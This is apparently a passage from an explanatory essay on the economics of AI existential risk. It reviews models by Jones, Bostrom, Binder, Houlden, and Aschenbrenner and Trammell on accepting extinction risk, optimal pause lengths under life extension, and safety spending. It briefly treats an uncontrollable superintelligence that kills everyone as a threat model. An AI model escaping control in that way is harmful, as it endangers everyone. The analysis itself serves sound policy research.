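Jones worked out the cutoff for a society deciding once whether to adopt AI. His formula can also be applied to a society that has already gained a longer life. In every case below, AI offers infinite consumption, γ = 2, ρ = 1% (after deducting for births), and growth without AI is 2%. The first two cutoffs are Jones's, and the others are illustrations.

| Life expectancy without the AI | Life expectancy with the AI | Consumption (today = 1) | Risk cutoff |
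|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 200 years | 1 | 30.4% |
| 100 years | 100 years | 1 | 7.1% |
| 200 years | 200 years | 1 | 6.1% |
| 200 years | 200 years | 10 | 0.6% |
| 200 years | 400 years | 1 | 21.8% |
| 200 years | 400 years | 10 | 17.2% |

The society in the top row stands to gain both longer lives and infinite wealth, and would accept nearly a one-in-three chance of extinction to get them. Suppose it takes the gamble and survives, but the AI only doubles life expectancy, and a more powerful system could then provide infinite wealth. Total wellbeing per person without the second system is 7/0.015 − 1/0.035, or 438.1. With it, everyone would live at the ceiling on flow utility, for a total of 7/0.015, or 466.7. The cutoff is therefore 1 − 438.1/466.7, or 6.1%. If the first AI had also made people ten times richer, they would already be so close to the ceiling that the cutoff would be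 only 0.6%.

The cutoff falls by about 30 percentage points from the top row of the table to 0.6%. Taking the steps in the table's order, 23 of those points come from the AI no longer lengthening life, between five and six from higher income, and only one from the longer life that people already have. Longer life has even that effect only because people who live to 200 see more of the growth that would have come without AI.

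As the wage studies showed, economists disagree about whether the value of life rises faster than income. If it rises exactly in step with income, flow utility has no ceiling and infinite consumption would justify almost any risk, so a better test is a smaller gain, such as a permanent 50% rise in consumption, with no growth otherwise and ρ at 1%. If the AI also doubles a 100-year life expectancy, the cutoff is 29.9% for γ = 5/6, where the income elasticity is 1, and 28.9% for γ = 2. Once there is no more longevity to gain, the cutoffs are 6.5% and 5.3%. A tenfold rise in income then lowers the cutoff for γ = 2 to 0.5% but leaves the cutoff for γ = 5/6 at 6.5%. Most of the extra caution would therefore remain even if Jones were wrong about how the value of life changes with income.

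The fall depends much more on another assumption, that a year of life can't get much better. In Bostrom's formula it can, and if the death rate didn't change, doubling the quality of life would justify a 50% risk no matter how long people already lived. His idea of quality includes better health and restored abilities as well as extra consumption. A society that already had youthful health and great wealth might find it hard to double the quality of life again, but the models don't rule it out.

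If life extension were expensive or slow to spread, some people would still be waiting for it at the second gamble, when others had already doubled their lives. Suppose two people discount the future at 1% a year and care only about how many years they live. One has 40 years left and would get 200 from a new AI, so a risk of up to 57% would be worth taking. The other already has 200 years and would gain nothing. Averages for the whole society would hide this disagreement.

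### If life could always double again

The table above also shows that people would accept a 21.8% risk if the next AI could double their lives from 200 years to 400. People who already have long lives can still benefit from much longer ones.

Without discounting, doubling lifespans justifies a 50% risk of extinction however long people already live, whether the doubling takes them from 40 years to 80 or from 1,400 to 2,800. A society could accept one such gamble after another, and after five it would have only about a 3% chance of still existing. Expected life would be no shorter than at the start, because people would live 32 times as long if the society survived.

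Making each added year worth less than the one before doesn't necessarily change this. In Bostrom's version, a lifetime of L years is worth L to the power 0.74, so every doubling multiplies its value by 1.67 and the cutoff is always 40%. People are more cautious than they would be if every year counted equally, but they don't become more cautious as their lives get longer.

Discounting does change the pattern, as these illustrative cutoffs for a doubling of life show:

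| Remaining life before and after | No discounting | Power function, no discounting | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 80 years | 50% | 40% | 36% | 23% |
| 100 and 200 years | 50% | 40% | 25% | 13% |
| 400 and 800 years | 50% | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| 1,400 and 2,800 years | 50% | 40% | 3% | 1% |

At ρ = 1%, a person with 1,400 years left to live would accept only a 3% risk to double that time, and at most a 7% risk to be completely free from ordinary death.

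Discounting has this effect because it caps the value of a lifetime, much as a γ above 1 caps the value of a year. At a discount rate of 1%, an endless life is worth 100 years lived now, and a life expectancy of 1,400 years is already worth 93% of that. Under any cap, if the life that people already expect is worth 93% of the best possible life, no extension can justify a risk above 7%.

Much therefore depends on whether people should discount their own later years. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a year of life three centuries from now counts for about 5% as much as the coming year. Someone who expects to be alive and well then might think this far too low, while someone else might care as little about their distant self as about a stranger. If people with very long lives came to care more about the far future, they would have more to lose from a catastrophe but also more to gain from each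 further doubling.

The other possible limit is physical. Bostrom gets his figure of 1,400 years by assuming that everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Most deaths at that age have external causes, such as accidents and violence. Anti-ageing medicine would do little to prevent these, so doubling lifespans again would also require halving deaths from these causes. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could reduce them, and regards 1,400 years as a cautious figure. He also mentions the more radical possibility that people could copy their minds into computers and keep backups.

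The benefit of longevity also shrinks if progress adds a fixed number of years instead of multiplying the years people have. Without discounting, 20 extra years justify a 33% risk for someone with 40 years left but only a 1.4% risk for someone with 1,400. Anyone who argues for a second gamble on the grounds of longer life therefore has to state the gain as a proportion of the years people already have, not just as a number of years.

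### Could a life be long enough?

Some philosophers doubt that extra centuries would be worth much. In 1973, Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would become intolerably tedious for a person who kept the same character. His example was Elina Makropulos, the heroine of a Karel Čapek play, who has taken an elixir of life and been 42 for three hundred years. Everything that could matter to her has already happened, so she refuses to take the elixir again and dies. Williams was arguing against immortality, so someone could agree with him and still want to live to 200.

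Bostrom discusses a more restrictive idea, the "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living well beyond 70 makes a person hardly any better off. He distinguishes it from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, which says that everyone should have the chance of a normal lifespan. If it became normal to live to 500, a full cup would still be about 70 years, but a fair innings would presumably become 500 years, and a catastrophe would then deprive nearly everyone of it.

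If the full-cup view were right, people today should be more careful with AI. Bostrom explains that the young would have much to lose from an early launch, while the prospect of very long lives would no longer hold most of its appeal. But in a long-lived society, the same view could justify more risk. With a stable population and a life expectancy of 1,400 years, only about 5% of people would be under 70. Everyone else would already have a full cup and little to lose by dying. If they could still gain from a better quality of life, as Bostrom allows, they might welcome a gamble that was terrible for the young.

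Bostrom rejects the full-cup view. He suspects it appeals to people because old age now brings illness, loneliness and the loss of friends, and that they would feel differently if they could stay healthy among people who also had long lives ahead. He cites a 1998 study in which researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year of life they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who made decisions on the patients' behalf expected them to give up more.

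An 80-year-old patient's wish for one more year suggests that people are poor judges of how much someone much older than themselves wants to go on living, though it doesn't show how a healthy person would feel about a fourth century of life. When the researchers asked the surviving patients again a year later, the patients were willing to give up even less time than before.

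## Does life extension make it worth waiting longer for safer AI?

Yes, because people who expect to live for centuries lose little by waiting a few decades. The cutoffs so far came from a choice between launching an AI now and never launching it, but society can also launch it later if researchers can make it safer in the meantime. Waiting lowers the chance of a catastrophe, but some people die before the launch and miss any benefits. Life extension prevents most of those deaths. How much longer people should wait depends mainly on how heavily they discount the future and how fast safety research progresses.

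### Waiting for a lower risk

In 2021, Damon Binder published a minimal model of this trade-off, which Bostrom lists as one of the forerunners of his own. In the model, humanity faces a constant yearly probability b of extinction from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. A successful launch of superintelligent AI would end that danger, but the launch kills everyone with probability δ. Safety research lowers δ at a proportional rate k each year.

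If humanity waits another year, the launch risk falls by about kδ. But humanity may not survive the year, and that would waste a launch that had a 1 − δ chance of success. The gain and the loss are equal when kδ = b(1 − δ), so the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

δ = b / (k + b).

With k at 10% and b, the annual risk from other dangers, at 0.1%, humanity should wait until the launch risk falls to about 1%. If b is 1% instead, it should launch when the launch risk falls to about 9%.

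Someone who cares only about their own survival would put their own death rate in place of b. A person with 40 years left has a death rate of about 2.5% a year, and would launch at a risk of 20%. That is far too early for anyone whose main concern is that humanity survives. Life extension would close most of this gap, since a person with a life expectancy of 1,400 years would wait until the risk was down to 0.7%. (These figures are illustrations, and they leave out everything except surviving until a successful launch and through it.)

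Bostrom's first timing model uses the same lifespans as his simple calculation, 40 years without a launch and 1,400 after a successful one. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait is zero when the risk starts at 5% and 9.4 years when it starts at 50%. Most of the waits he calculated are under ten years, except where the risk starts very high and falls slowly.

He then added discounting, a better life after the launch, and a diminishing value of extra years. These are his best waiting times when the risk starts at 50%:

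| Yearly fall in risk | No discounting | ρ = 3% | ρ = 3%, life twice as good after launch | The same, with each added year worth less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | never launch | launch now | launch now |
| 0.1% | launch now | 142 years | launch now | 1.9 years |
| 1% | launch now | 29 years | launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
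| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

In the first column, very slow and very fast safety progress both lead to an early launch. With very slow progress, waiting adds too little safety to make up for the deaths in the meantime, and with very fast progress, the safety work is soon finished.

Heavier discounting can lengthen or shorten the best wait before launch. If AI only makes life longer, people who discount more heavily care less about the extra centuries and wait longer. With 10% progress a year, the best wait rises from 10.4 years at a discount rate (ρ) of 1.5% to 12.5 years at 5%. If life also becomes twice as good, impatient people want the better life sooner, and the best wait falls from 7.7 years to 5.7 over the same range.

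### When to launch

All these models start from today's death rate. A general rule helps show what happens when that rate falls before the launch.

As in the earlier cutoffs, m₀ and q₀ are the death rate and quality of life before a launch, and m₁ and q₁ are those after a successful one. A successful launch is worth W = q₁ / (ρ + m₁) to each person who lives to see it. Putting it off for a short time has three effects, each measured here per year of delay:

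- People live ordinary lives in the meantime, which are worth q₀.
- The launch becomes safer, which is worth kδW.
- Some people die before the launch, and the others have to wait for its benefits. This costs (ρ + m₀)(1 − δ)W.

Waiting stops being worthwhile when the first two add up to no more than the third. Solving for δ gives the risk at which to launch:

δ = [(ρ + m₀) − (q₀/q₁)(ρ + m₁)] / (k + ρ + m₀).

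This is the same threshold that Bostrom derives in an appendix, written in different symbols. It is also the product of two simpler quantities:

δ = [1 − (q₀/q₁)(ρ + m₁)/(ρ + m₀)] · [(ρ + m₀) / (k + ρ + m₀)].

The first bracket is the highest acceptable risk when the choice is to launch now or never. The second is always below 1 and shows how much the option of waiting lowers that cutoff. Life extension shrinks the first bracket because people have less to gain from launching, and the second because they lose less by waiting.

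The illustrative figures below assume that k = 10%, the starting risk is 50%, and life after the launch is twice as good, with a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

| Discount rate | Life expectancy before launch | Cutoff, now or never | Second bracket | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 40 years | 72.1% | 35.5% | 25.6% | 6.7 years |
| 3% | 1,400 years | 50.0% | 23.5% | 11.7% | 14.5 years |
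| 0 | 40 years | 98.6% | 20.0% | 19.7% | 9.3 years |
| 0 | 1,400 years | 50.0% | 0.7% | 0.35% | 49.5 years |

At a discount rate of 3%, life extension roughly halves the risk worth taking and doubles the wait. Without discounting, it cuts the risk worth taking by a factor of more than 50, and people wait half a century. Nearly all of that change comes from people losing less by waiting, which shrinks the second bracket 28-fold. The cutoff when the choice is to launch now or never only halves.

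Life extension also makes people less likely to die during the wait, even though the wait is longer. With 40 years left on average, about 21% of people would die during a 9.3-year wait. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years, only about 3.5% would die during a 49.5-year wait.

If the launch would make life neither longer nor better, the first bracket is zero and no risk is worth taking, however long people have waited. If it would make life better but not longer, people who never died of ordinary causes would still launch eventually, provided they discounted the future. At ρ = 3%, they would launch once the risk had fallen to about 11.5%. If they didn't discount the future, they would lose nothing by waiting, so they would wait for the risk to reach zero.

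Doubling the quality of life may be unrealistic. In Jones's formula with γ = 2, even unlimited consumption makes a year of life only a sixth better than today. If wealth is the only source of better years and ρ is 3%, people with 40 years left should wait about ten years to launch, until the risk is 18.5%. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years, they should wait 27 years, until the risk is 3.4%. If they were also ten times richer before the launch, they should wait 50 years, until the risk is 0.3%. So when flow utility has a ceiling, greater wealth and longer lives both lengthen the wait.

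Life extension has an even larger effect when safety research is slower. Suppose the risk falls by only 2% a year and life after the launch is twice as good. People with 40 years left would launch immediately at a 50% risk, whether they discounted at 3% or not at all. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years, they would wait 25 years if they discounted at 3% and about 168 years if they didn't discount.

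Waits that long depend on safety research continuing and nobody else launching first. Bostrom warns that, among other risks, a pause could move work to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, and computing power could build up until progress resumed in a sudden rush. A temporary pause could also become a permanent ban. He suggests this could happen without anyone wanting it if the people in charge always belonged to a group that did best by waiting a few more decades. In a society without ageing, almost everyone would belong to that group.

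Dangers that curing ageing doesn't remove, such as nuclear war, also shorten the wait. If they add 0.1 percentage points to the annual death rate and a successful launch would end them, the 49.5-year wait in the table falls to about 36 years, and people launch when the risk is 1.3%.

### When AI is dangerous every year

Houlden also used his extension of Jones's stopping model to study pauses. In this model, a pause makes the AI safer for as long as it runs afterwards. Without a pause, the yearly risk is 1%, and the economy grows by 30% a year while the AI is on.

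He began with a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raised welfare only when γ was low and either the planner discounted little or the risk fell to 0.9%. The largest gain was 3.27% of the discounted value of the future, and losses in the other cases were at most about 0.4%.

He then let the planner choose how long to pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of the pause. For one planner, the best pause was five years, which cut the yearly risk to 0.6%. With a lower discount rate, the best pause was 13 years, which cut it to 0.27%. In most other cases no pause was worthwhile, but in August 2025 he reported a mistake in the code, which had sometimes selected an option that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. The corrected code finds that pausing is worthwhile in more cases.

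The effect of the discount rate is easier to trust. People who give more weight to the future lose less from a delay and gain more from a safer AI. Houlden didn't model life extension in these exercises, but for someone who counts only their own future, a lower death rate works like a lower discount rate, because the weight on later years depends on the sum of the two (ρ + m).

### When the system already exists

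Bostrom expects safety progress to come in bursts, although a steady rate is a convenient assumption. Until someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he doesn't define precisely, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once AGI exists, they can test the real system under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to help with the research. He calls the resulting jump in safety a "safety windfall" and expects progress to slow afterward as the easy problems run out.

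In one of his scenarios, AGI is available immediately. The risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year after that. A starting risk of 50% therefore drops to 35% after 3.6 months, 26% after 1.3 years and 20% after 6.3 years. The best pauses often end at one of these points, because the risk suddenly starts to fall more slowly.

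Bostrom then changed the death rate at the point when AGI is available but not yet launched. These are the best pauses in the same scenario, where life after the launch is twice as good and each added year is worth a little less than the one before.

| Starting risk | Death rate stays at 1/40, ρ = 3% | Falls to 1/1,400, ρ = 3% | Falls to 1/1,400, ρ = 1.5% | Doubles to 1/20, ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
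| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 2.9 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 6.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years | 2.6 years |

At a discount rate (ρ) of 3%, nearly eliminating ordinary death adds five years to the pause when the starting risk is 50%, and nothing when it is 20%. Bostrom gives two reasons for this limited effect. First, most of the safety gains come early, so even a short pause captures them. Second, people already discount the future more for impatience, at 3% a year, than for mortality (m₀), at 2.5%. Life extension removes nearly all of the mortality, but this only lowers ρ + m₀ from 5.5% to 3.1%.

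With a discount rate (ρ) of 1.5%, the best pause for a starting risk of 50% is 14.9 years. That column changes both the discount rate and the death rate, so it can't be compared directly with the first. If the death rate had stayed at 1/40, an illustrative calculation with Bostrom's formulas puts the best pause at only about a year and a half. Less discounting therefore makes little difference by itself, but it lets the lower death rate have its full effect.

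Even the 14.9-year pause leaves a launch risk of about 17%. People accept that risk because safety is improving by only 2% a year by then, and waiting longer would further delay a life twice as good.

The size of the effect also depends on how much safety work happens before AGI arrives. In another of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is 20 years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. A risk that starts at 50% would be about 6% when AGI arrives, and the best pause at ρ = 3% is 3.6 months with or without life extension.

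When Bostrom let society speed up AGI as well as pause before launching it, the best plan was often to do both. For example, if AGI would otherwise take five years and the risk starts at 20%, the best plan is to build it at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He calculated these results with today's death rates and didn't redo them with longer lives. Society has two reasons to hurry in his analysis, which are that people die while they wait for AGI and that researchers learn faster once they have the real system. Life extension would weaken the first reason but not the second.

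Researchers can also use a pause to learn how dangerous the system is. In a further version of the model, nobody knows the starting risk, and researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another 20%. A system with a 30% chance of killing everyone fails a test 30% of the time. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing. In the table's scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If safety improves faster in the middle years, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the average risk, because people launch promising systems sooner. A society with a low death rate would lose fewer lives while waiting for more tests.

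### Before the cure arrives

Waiting can make sense as soon as people expect longer lives. In Bostrom's example, everyone becomes confident that medicine will slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, even without AGI. They might then prefer to launch AGI in 50 years, when the risk from launching it is very low. Over those 50 years, they would face about as much risk of death as in nine and a half years at today's rates. Someone with 40 years left on average would have a 21% chance of dying before the launch, compared with 71% if medicine stayed as it is.

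Suppose that, in the earlier example (a starting risk of 50%, k = 10% and a life twice as good after the launch), a cure for ageing is certain to arrive on a known date and immediately cuts the death rate to 1/1,400. Without discounting, people should wait for the cure, and then until the launch is very safe, if the cure is no more than about 17 years away. At ρ = 3%, it has to be less than ten years away. If the cure is further off, it is better to launch before it arrives, because too many people would die waiting for it.

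These examples treat the cure as certain. Bostrom says that life extension without superintelligence could considerably delay the best launch date, but a commenter on the forum version of his paper objected that he never estimates how likely it is. Although Bostrom models the progress of safety research in great detail, his main tables in effect assign such life extension zero probability.

Bostrom expects little from medicine in the short run because new treatments take time to test and spread. He thinks life extension by other routes is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away. If death rates change suddenly around the time AGI arrives, he expects them to rise, because less advanced AI could spread biological weapons or help start a war. That would shorten the best pause, as the last column of the table shows. In the forum discussion, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine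 would justify a longer wait, but noted that it had been slow so far. He also thought AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which would be another reason for any pause to come late. He gave no numerical estimates for any of this.

The missing number matters most when the launch risk is already low enough to accept. If the risk is 50% and falling by 10% a year, people should wait at least 6.7 years even if they expect nothing from medicine, so they lose nothing by watching how the research goes during that time. But if the risk is already down to 15%, with the same rate of progress and no discounting, people with 40 years left and no prospect of a cure should launch now. If they will find out in five years whether a cure works, waiting for the answer is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above about 69%.

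That standard is demanding, and if Bostrom is right about the pace of medicine, it supports his choice to leave life extension out of his main tables. But it applies only to a cure that is independent of the dangerous system. Bostrom accepts that AI could help produce a medical breakthrough without a full launch, either through weaker systems or through narrow uses of AGI. If so, people could gain longer lives first and lose little by waiting for the rest.

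## Does a rising value of life call for slower growth, or for faster growth and more safety spending?

A rising value of life can support either slower growth or faster growth with more safety spending, depending on what makes AI dangerous and on whether money alone can make it safer. Jones's case for giving up growth rests on the idea that richer people care more about survival. The strongest reply uses the same idea to argue for faster growth. If wealth leads people to buy safety, a society that gets rich sooner also becomes safe sooner and spends fewer years in danger.

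### Growing out of danger

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, worked out this reply in the first version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, which he drafted in 2019 and released in 2020. He kept the two sectors of Jones's main model, one for consumption and one for safety, but changed the danger. In Jones's model, people die one at a time. Aschenbrenner wanted to study catastrophes that end civilisation, and he assumed that economic activity makes them more likely. The hazard rate, which is the yearly probability of such a catastrophe, is

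δ = d · C^ε · H^(−β),

where C is total consumption, H is the total quantity of safety goods and d is a constant. A 1% rise in consumption raises the hazard by about ε percent, and a 1% rise in safety goods lowers it by about β percent. Aschenbrenner used totals instead of amounts per person because the danger from, say, nuclear weapons depends on how many there are in the world.

If society keeps the same proportion of scientists and workers in each sector, both sectors grow equally fast. The hazard then falls towards zero without any special effort if β is larger than ε. If ε is larger, the hazard climbs as long as the economy grows, and a catastrophe eventually happens.

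A planner would change the proportions. The best division of workers satisfies

(workers in safety) / (workers in consumption) = β · δ · V / (1 − ε · δ · V),

where V is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. The numerator matches Jones's rule, with catastrophe in place of ordinary death. The denominator appears because consumption now adds to the danger, so producing less of it also makes people safer. As an illustration, let β be 0.25, ε 0.4, the hazard 0.1% a year and V 300. About 8% of workers should then work on safety. If V doubles, the share rises to 16%.

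With γ above 1, V keeps rising as people get richer, and workers keep moving into safety. If ε is only moderately larger than β, the hazard first rises and then falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve and have used it to describe pollution that rises as a country industrialises and falls once its people can afford clean air. Aschenbrenner borrowed the phrase "time of perils" for the middle period, when people can already destroy themselves but aren't yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it. Faster growth during that time raises the hazard at first but improves the chance of surviving in the long run. If ε is much larger than β and new ideas quickly become harder to find, no policy can prevent an eventual catastrophe.

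"Faster growth" here means faster growth in what the economy could produce. When ε and β are both 0.25 and γ is 2, consumption grows at a fifth of its feasible rate under Aschenbrenner's formula. In Jones's model, with the same β and γ and with k equal to 1, it grows at half its feasible rate. Aschenbrenner's planner therefore gives up a larger share of feasible consumption growth than Jones's does.

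### Why standing still is dangerous too

In the 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell began with a simpler argument that leaves out money altogether. Suppose the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. They call this state risk, because the danger comes from being in a certain state and lasts as long as society stays there. The total risk is then the hazard at each level of technology multiplied by the years spent at that level, added up over all levels, and

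chance of long-run survival = e^(−total risk).

Imagine a dangerous stage with a hazard of 1% a year that takes 50 years to pass through, with safety afterwards. The chance of getting through is 61%. At double the speed it takes 25 years, and the chance is 78%. If society stops halfway, the hazard stays at 1% forever and a catastrophe is only a matter of time. (These figures are illustrations.)

Faster technological progress improves the odds of avoiding a catastrophe if more advanced technology eventually brings the hazard close to zero. Otherwise, a catastrophe will happen at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a disaster that returned the world to 1924. The hazard might be lower than it is today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

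The argument assumes that everything affecting the hazard speeds up together. But some safeguards may improve only as time passes, however fast technology advances, such as institutions that need years to earn trust. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, technology always adds danger while safeguards independent of it improve at a fixed pace, and speeding up technology lowers the chance of long-run survival to zero.

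The argument also doesn't show that later technology will be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people have mostly asserted the "time of perils" without a strong defence. They defend it themselves by arguing that richer people buy safety.

### The rise and fall of risk

In their main model, technology (A) sets the most that people could consume, and a planner decides what fraction x of it they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, through spending or through bans on dangerous products. The hazard is

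δ = d · A^a · x^r.

With x fixed, better technology always makes the world more dangerous. But because r is larger than a, people could lower the hazard by holding consumption constant and spending all the gains from better technology on safety.

At first the planner gives up nothing. People are poor enough for extra consumption to matter a great deal, and the hazard rises at a times the growth rate of technology, g. Eventually the value of extra consumption falls below the value of the safety it could buy. From then on x shrinks, and for γ above 1 the hazard ends up falling each year at the rate

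[(r − a)(γ − 1) / (r + γ − 1)] · g.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulated this with γ at 1.5, a at 1, r at 2, both technology growth and the discount rate at 2%, and today's hazard at 0.1% a year. In the simulation, the hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity's chance of long-run survival is about 65%. In the long run, the hazard falls by 0.4% a year and consumption grows by 0.8% a year, which is 40% of the rate technology would allow. A sudden jump in technology equal to ten years of growth would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

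The decline in the hazard depends on γ being above 1. The planner weighs the benefit of slightly more consumption against the extra risk to everything that comes later. When γ is above 1, flow utility has a ceiling, so the benefit shrinks towards zero while the future keeps its value, and the planner accepts less and less risk. At γ = 1 the hazard falls too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe, and below 1 it settles at a constant level above zero.

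So the case for faster growth depends on a high γ just as much as Jones's case for slower growth does. Direct estimates of the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life (VSL) are about 1. In this simulation a year of life is worth about four years of consumption, so an elasticity of 1 would imply a γ of 0.75. With the other settings unchanged, the hazard would then settle at 0.25% a year, and civilisation's expected remaining life from that point would be 400 years. If technology stopped today, the hazard would stay at 0.1% a year and civilisation's expected remaining life would be 1,000 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster growth can shorten civilisation's expected life when γ is below 1.

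### Is AI dangerous to have, or dangerous to build?

Delay looks harmful under state risk, but not necessarily under *transition risk*, which comes from each new advance. If developers carry out ten experiments and each has a 1% chance of killing everyone, the total risk is 9.6% whether they take five years or fifty. They can reduce it only by stopping before the last experiment. Jones assumed this kind of risk in his Russian roulette model and in his later work on AI.

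Speed matters again if rushed experiments are more dangerous. The illustrative table below follows a society through ten stages of AI development. Existing AI carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe a year. In the middle column, each advance adds a 2% risk at any speed. In the last column, each advance adds 2% if the stage takes a year, 4% if it takes six months, and 1% if it takes two years.

| Time per stage | Total risk, each advance equally risky at any speed | Total risk, faster advances riskier |
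|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 20% | 35% |
| 1 year | 22% | 22% |
| 2 years | 26% | 18% |
| 4 years | 33% | 22% |

In the middle column, going faster is always better. In the last column, spending two years on each stage is best, because at that point waiting is as dangerous as rushing.

The newest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (December 2025) concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that this rate may be finite if faster experimentation is disproportionately dangerous, but that it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk (quoted in *Strategy*, a 2026 commentary by the business newsletter 2PM). 2PM takes the paper to show that pausing doesn't reduce danger once danger exists. That goes too far, because the safest rate can be positive and still far below the current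 one, and a pause of a few years is different from stopping forever.

People who want to speed up AI tend to describe it as a state risk. *AI acceleration*, an essay in the newsletter Faster, Please!, argues that if safe AI takes ten steps, finishing them in five years instead of twenty means less time exposed to danger. Jones instead models a one-time launch decision, in which all the danger comes from adopting the AI. Both descriptions fit part of the problem. Jones worries about criminals who use AI to design a virus and about an "alien" superintelligence that people can't control. The first danger lasts as long as criminals have access to capable AI. The second is probably greatest when developers build or release a system more powerful than any before it.

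*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) includes both slower development and safety research. Slowing down adds months of living with existing AI but doesn't by itself make each advance less dangerous. It helps if researchers use the time to learn how to make later systems safer.

A planner responding to risk can also have reason to speed up, because some precautions protect against the risks of many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new viruses, for example, costs the same however many laboratories are at work, so it costs less per experiment when the experiments happen at the same time. Safety equipment that every laboratory needs doesn't offer this saving. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that shared precautions can make faster progress safer even when rushing raises the risk of each advance, provided that society is already giving up consumption for safety. They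 warn that their analysis is not a thorough study of transition risk.

The larger difficulty in applying their argument to AI is timing. In their simulation the hazard takes decades to peak and then falls slowly, while developers may build dangerous AI within years. Much of the wealth that would make people cautious would also come from the AI itself, so it would arrive after the riskiest launches. Faster growth in the rest of the economy would make people richer before they had to decide how much risk to accept from AI, but faster AI development would bring that decision forward.

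A commenter on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* says the argument for hurrying past the peak in risk may not hold if risk is low today and AI would raise it very high. The commenter adds that society could lower the peak without slowing growth by spending a larger share of its resources on safety, and suggests that most people worried about existential risk are trying to do this.

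### How much should society spend?

Jones calculated what such a policy would be worth in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He assumed that developers will build dangerous AI anyway. People spend part of their income on safety for several years, and at the end of that time AI kills everyone with probability δ. The best amount satisfies

safety spending / consumption = β · δ · V,

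where β is now the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. Jones first tried deliberately low numbers. With β at 0.01, a 1% risk and a life worth 180 years of consumption, people should spend 1.8% as much on safety as on consumption.

His full model needs two facts that nobody knows, which are how much of the risk money can remove and how quickly. In the baseline, spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. People have ten years to prepare, γ is 2, future generations count for nothing, and the VSL is $10 million. Jones then changed one assumption at a time:

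| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Five years to prepare | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Twenty years to prepare | 10.2% | 0.62% |
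| VSL of $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Future people count, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The baseline share is high because even a 1% risk threatens a life worth more than 100 years of consumption. Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including starting risks from zero to 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third. When he allowed starting risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

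Spending nothing is best when the starting risk is very small (0.1%, for example) or when money does little to reduce it (a fifth as much as in the baseline, for example). The results are therefore better evidence about the value of lives than about the value of safety research. Jones had no measurements of effectiveness and chose a range that seemed reasonable.

If γ is high, a rising value of life raises the share of GDP that should go to safety. In an illustrative calculation with Jones's baseline, people ten times richer should spend about 41% of GDP on safety instead of 16%. This assumes that they face the same risk and that a given share of GDP removes the same fraction of it. If the value of life rises exactly in step with income, the share is about 18% at any income. Longer life raises the share in either case. With γ = 2 and income unchanged, doubling the value of each person's remaining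 life would raise the share to about 23%.

Jones compares these sums with what people gave up during the Covid-19 pandemic. He estimates that the virus killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. Americans lost nearly 4% of GDP as they stayed at home and businesses closed. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous over the next decade. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

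The comparison shows that people will make large sacrifices to avoid a risk of this size, at least when they can see others dying. It is weak evidence of how much they should sacrifice. Jones accepts that the pandemic was short and that nobody thinks 4% was the ideal response. In an earlier paper with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he found that people should be willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid a virus with a death rate of 0.44%. People also understood how staying at home reduced infections, but nobody can yet say how much a billion dollars of AI research would improve safety.

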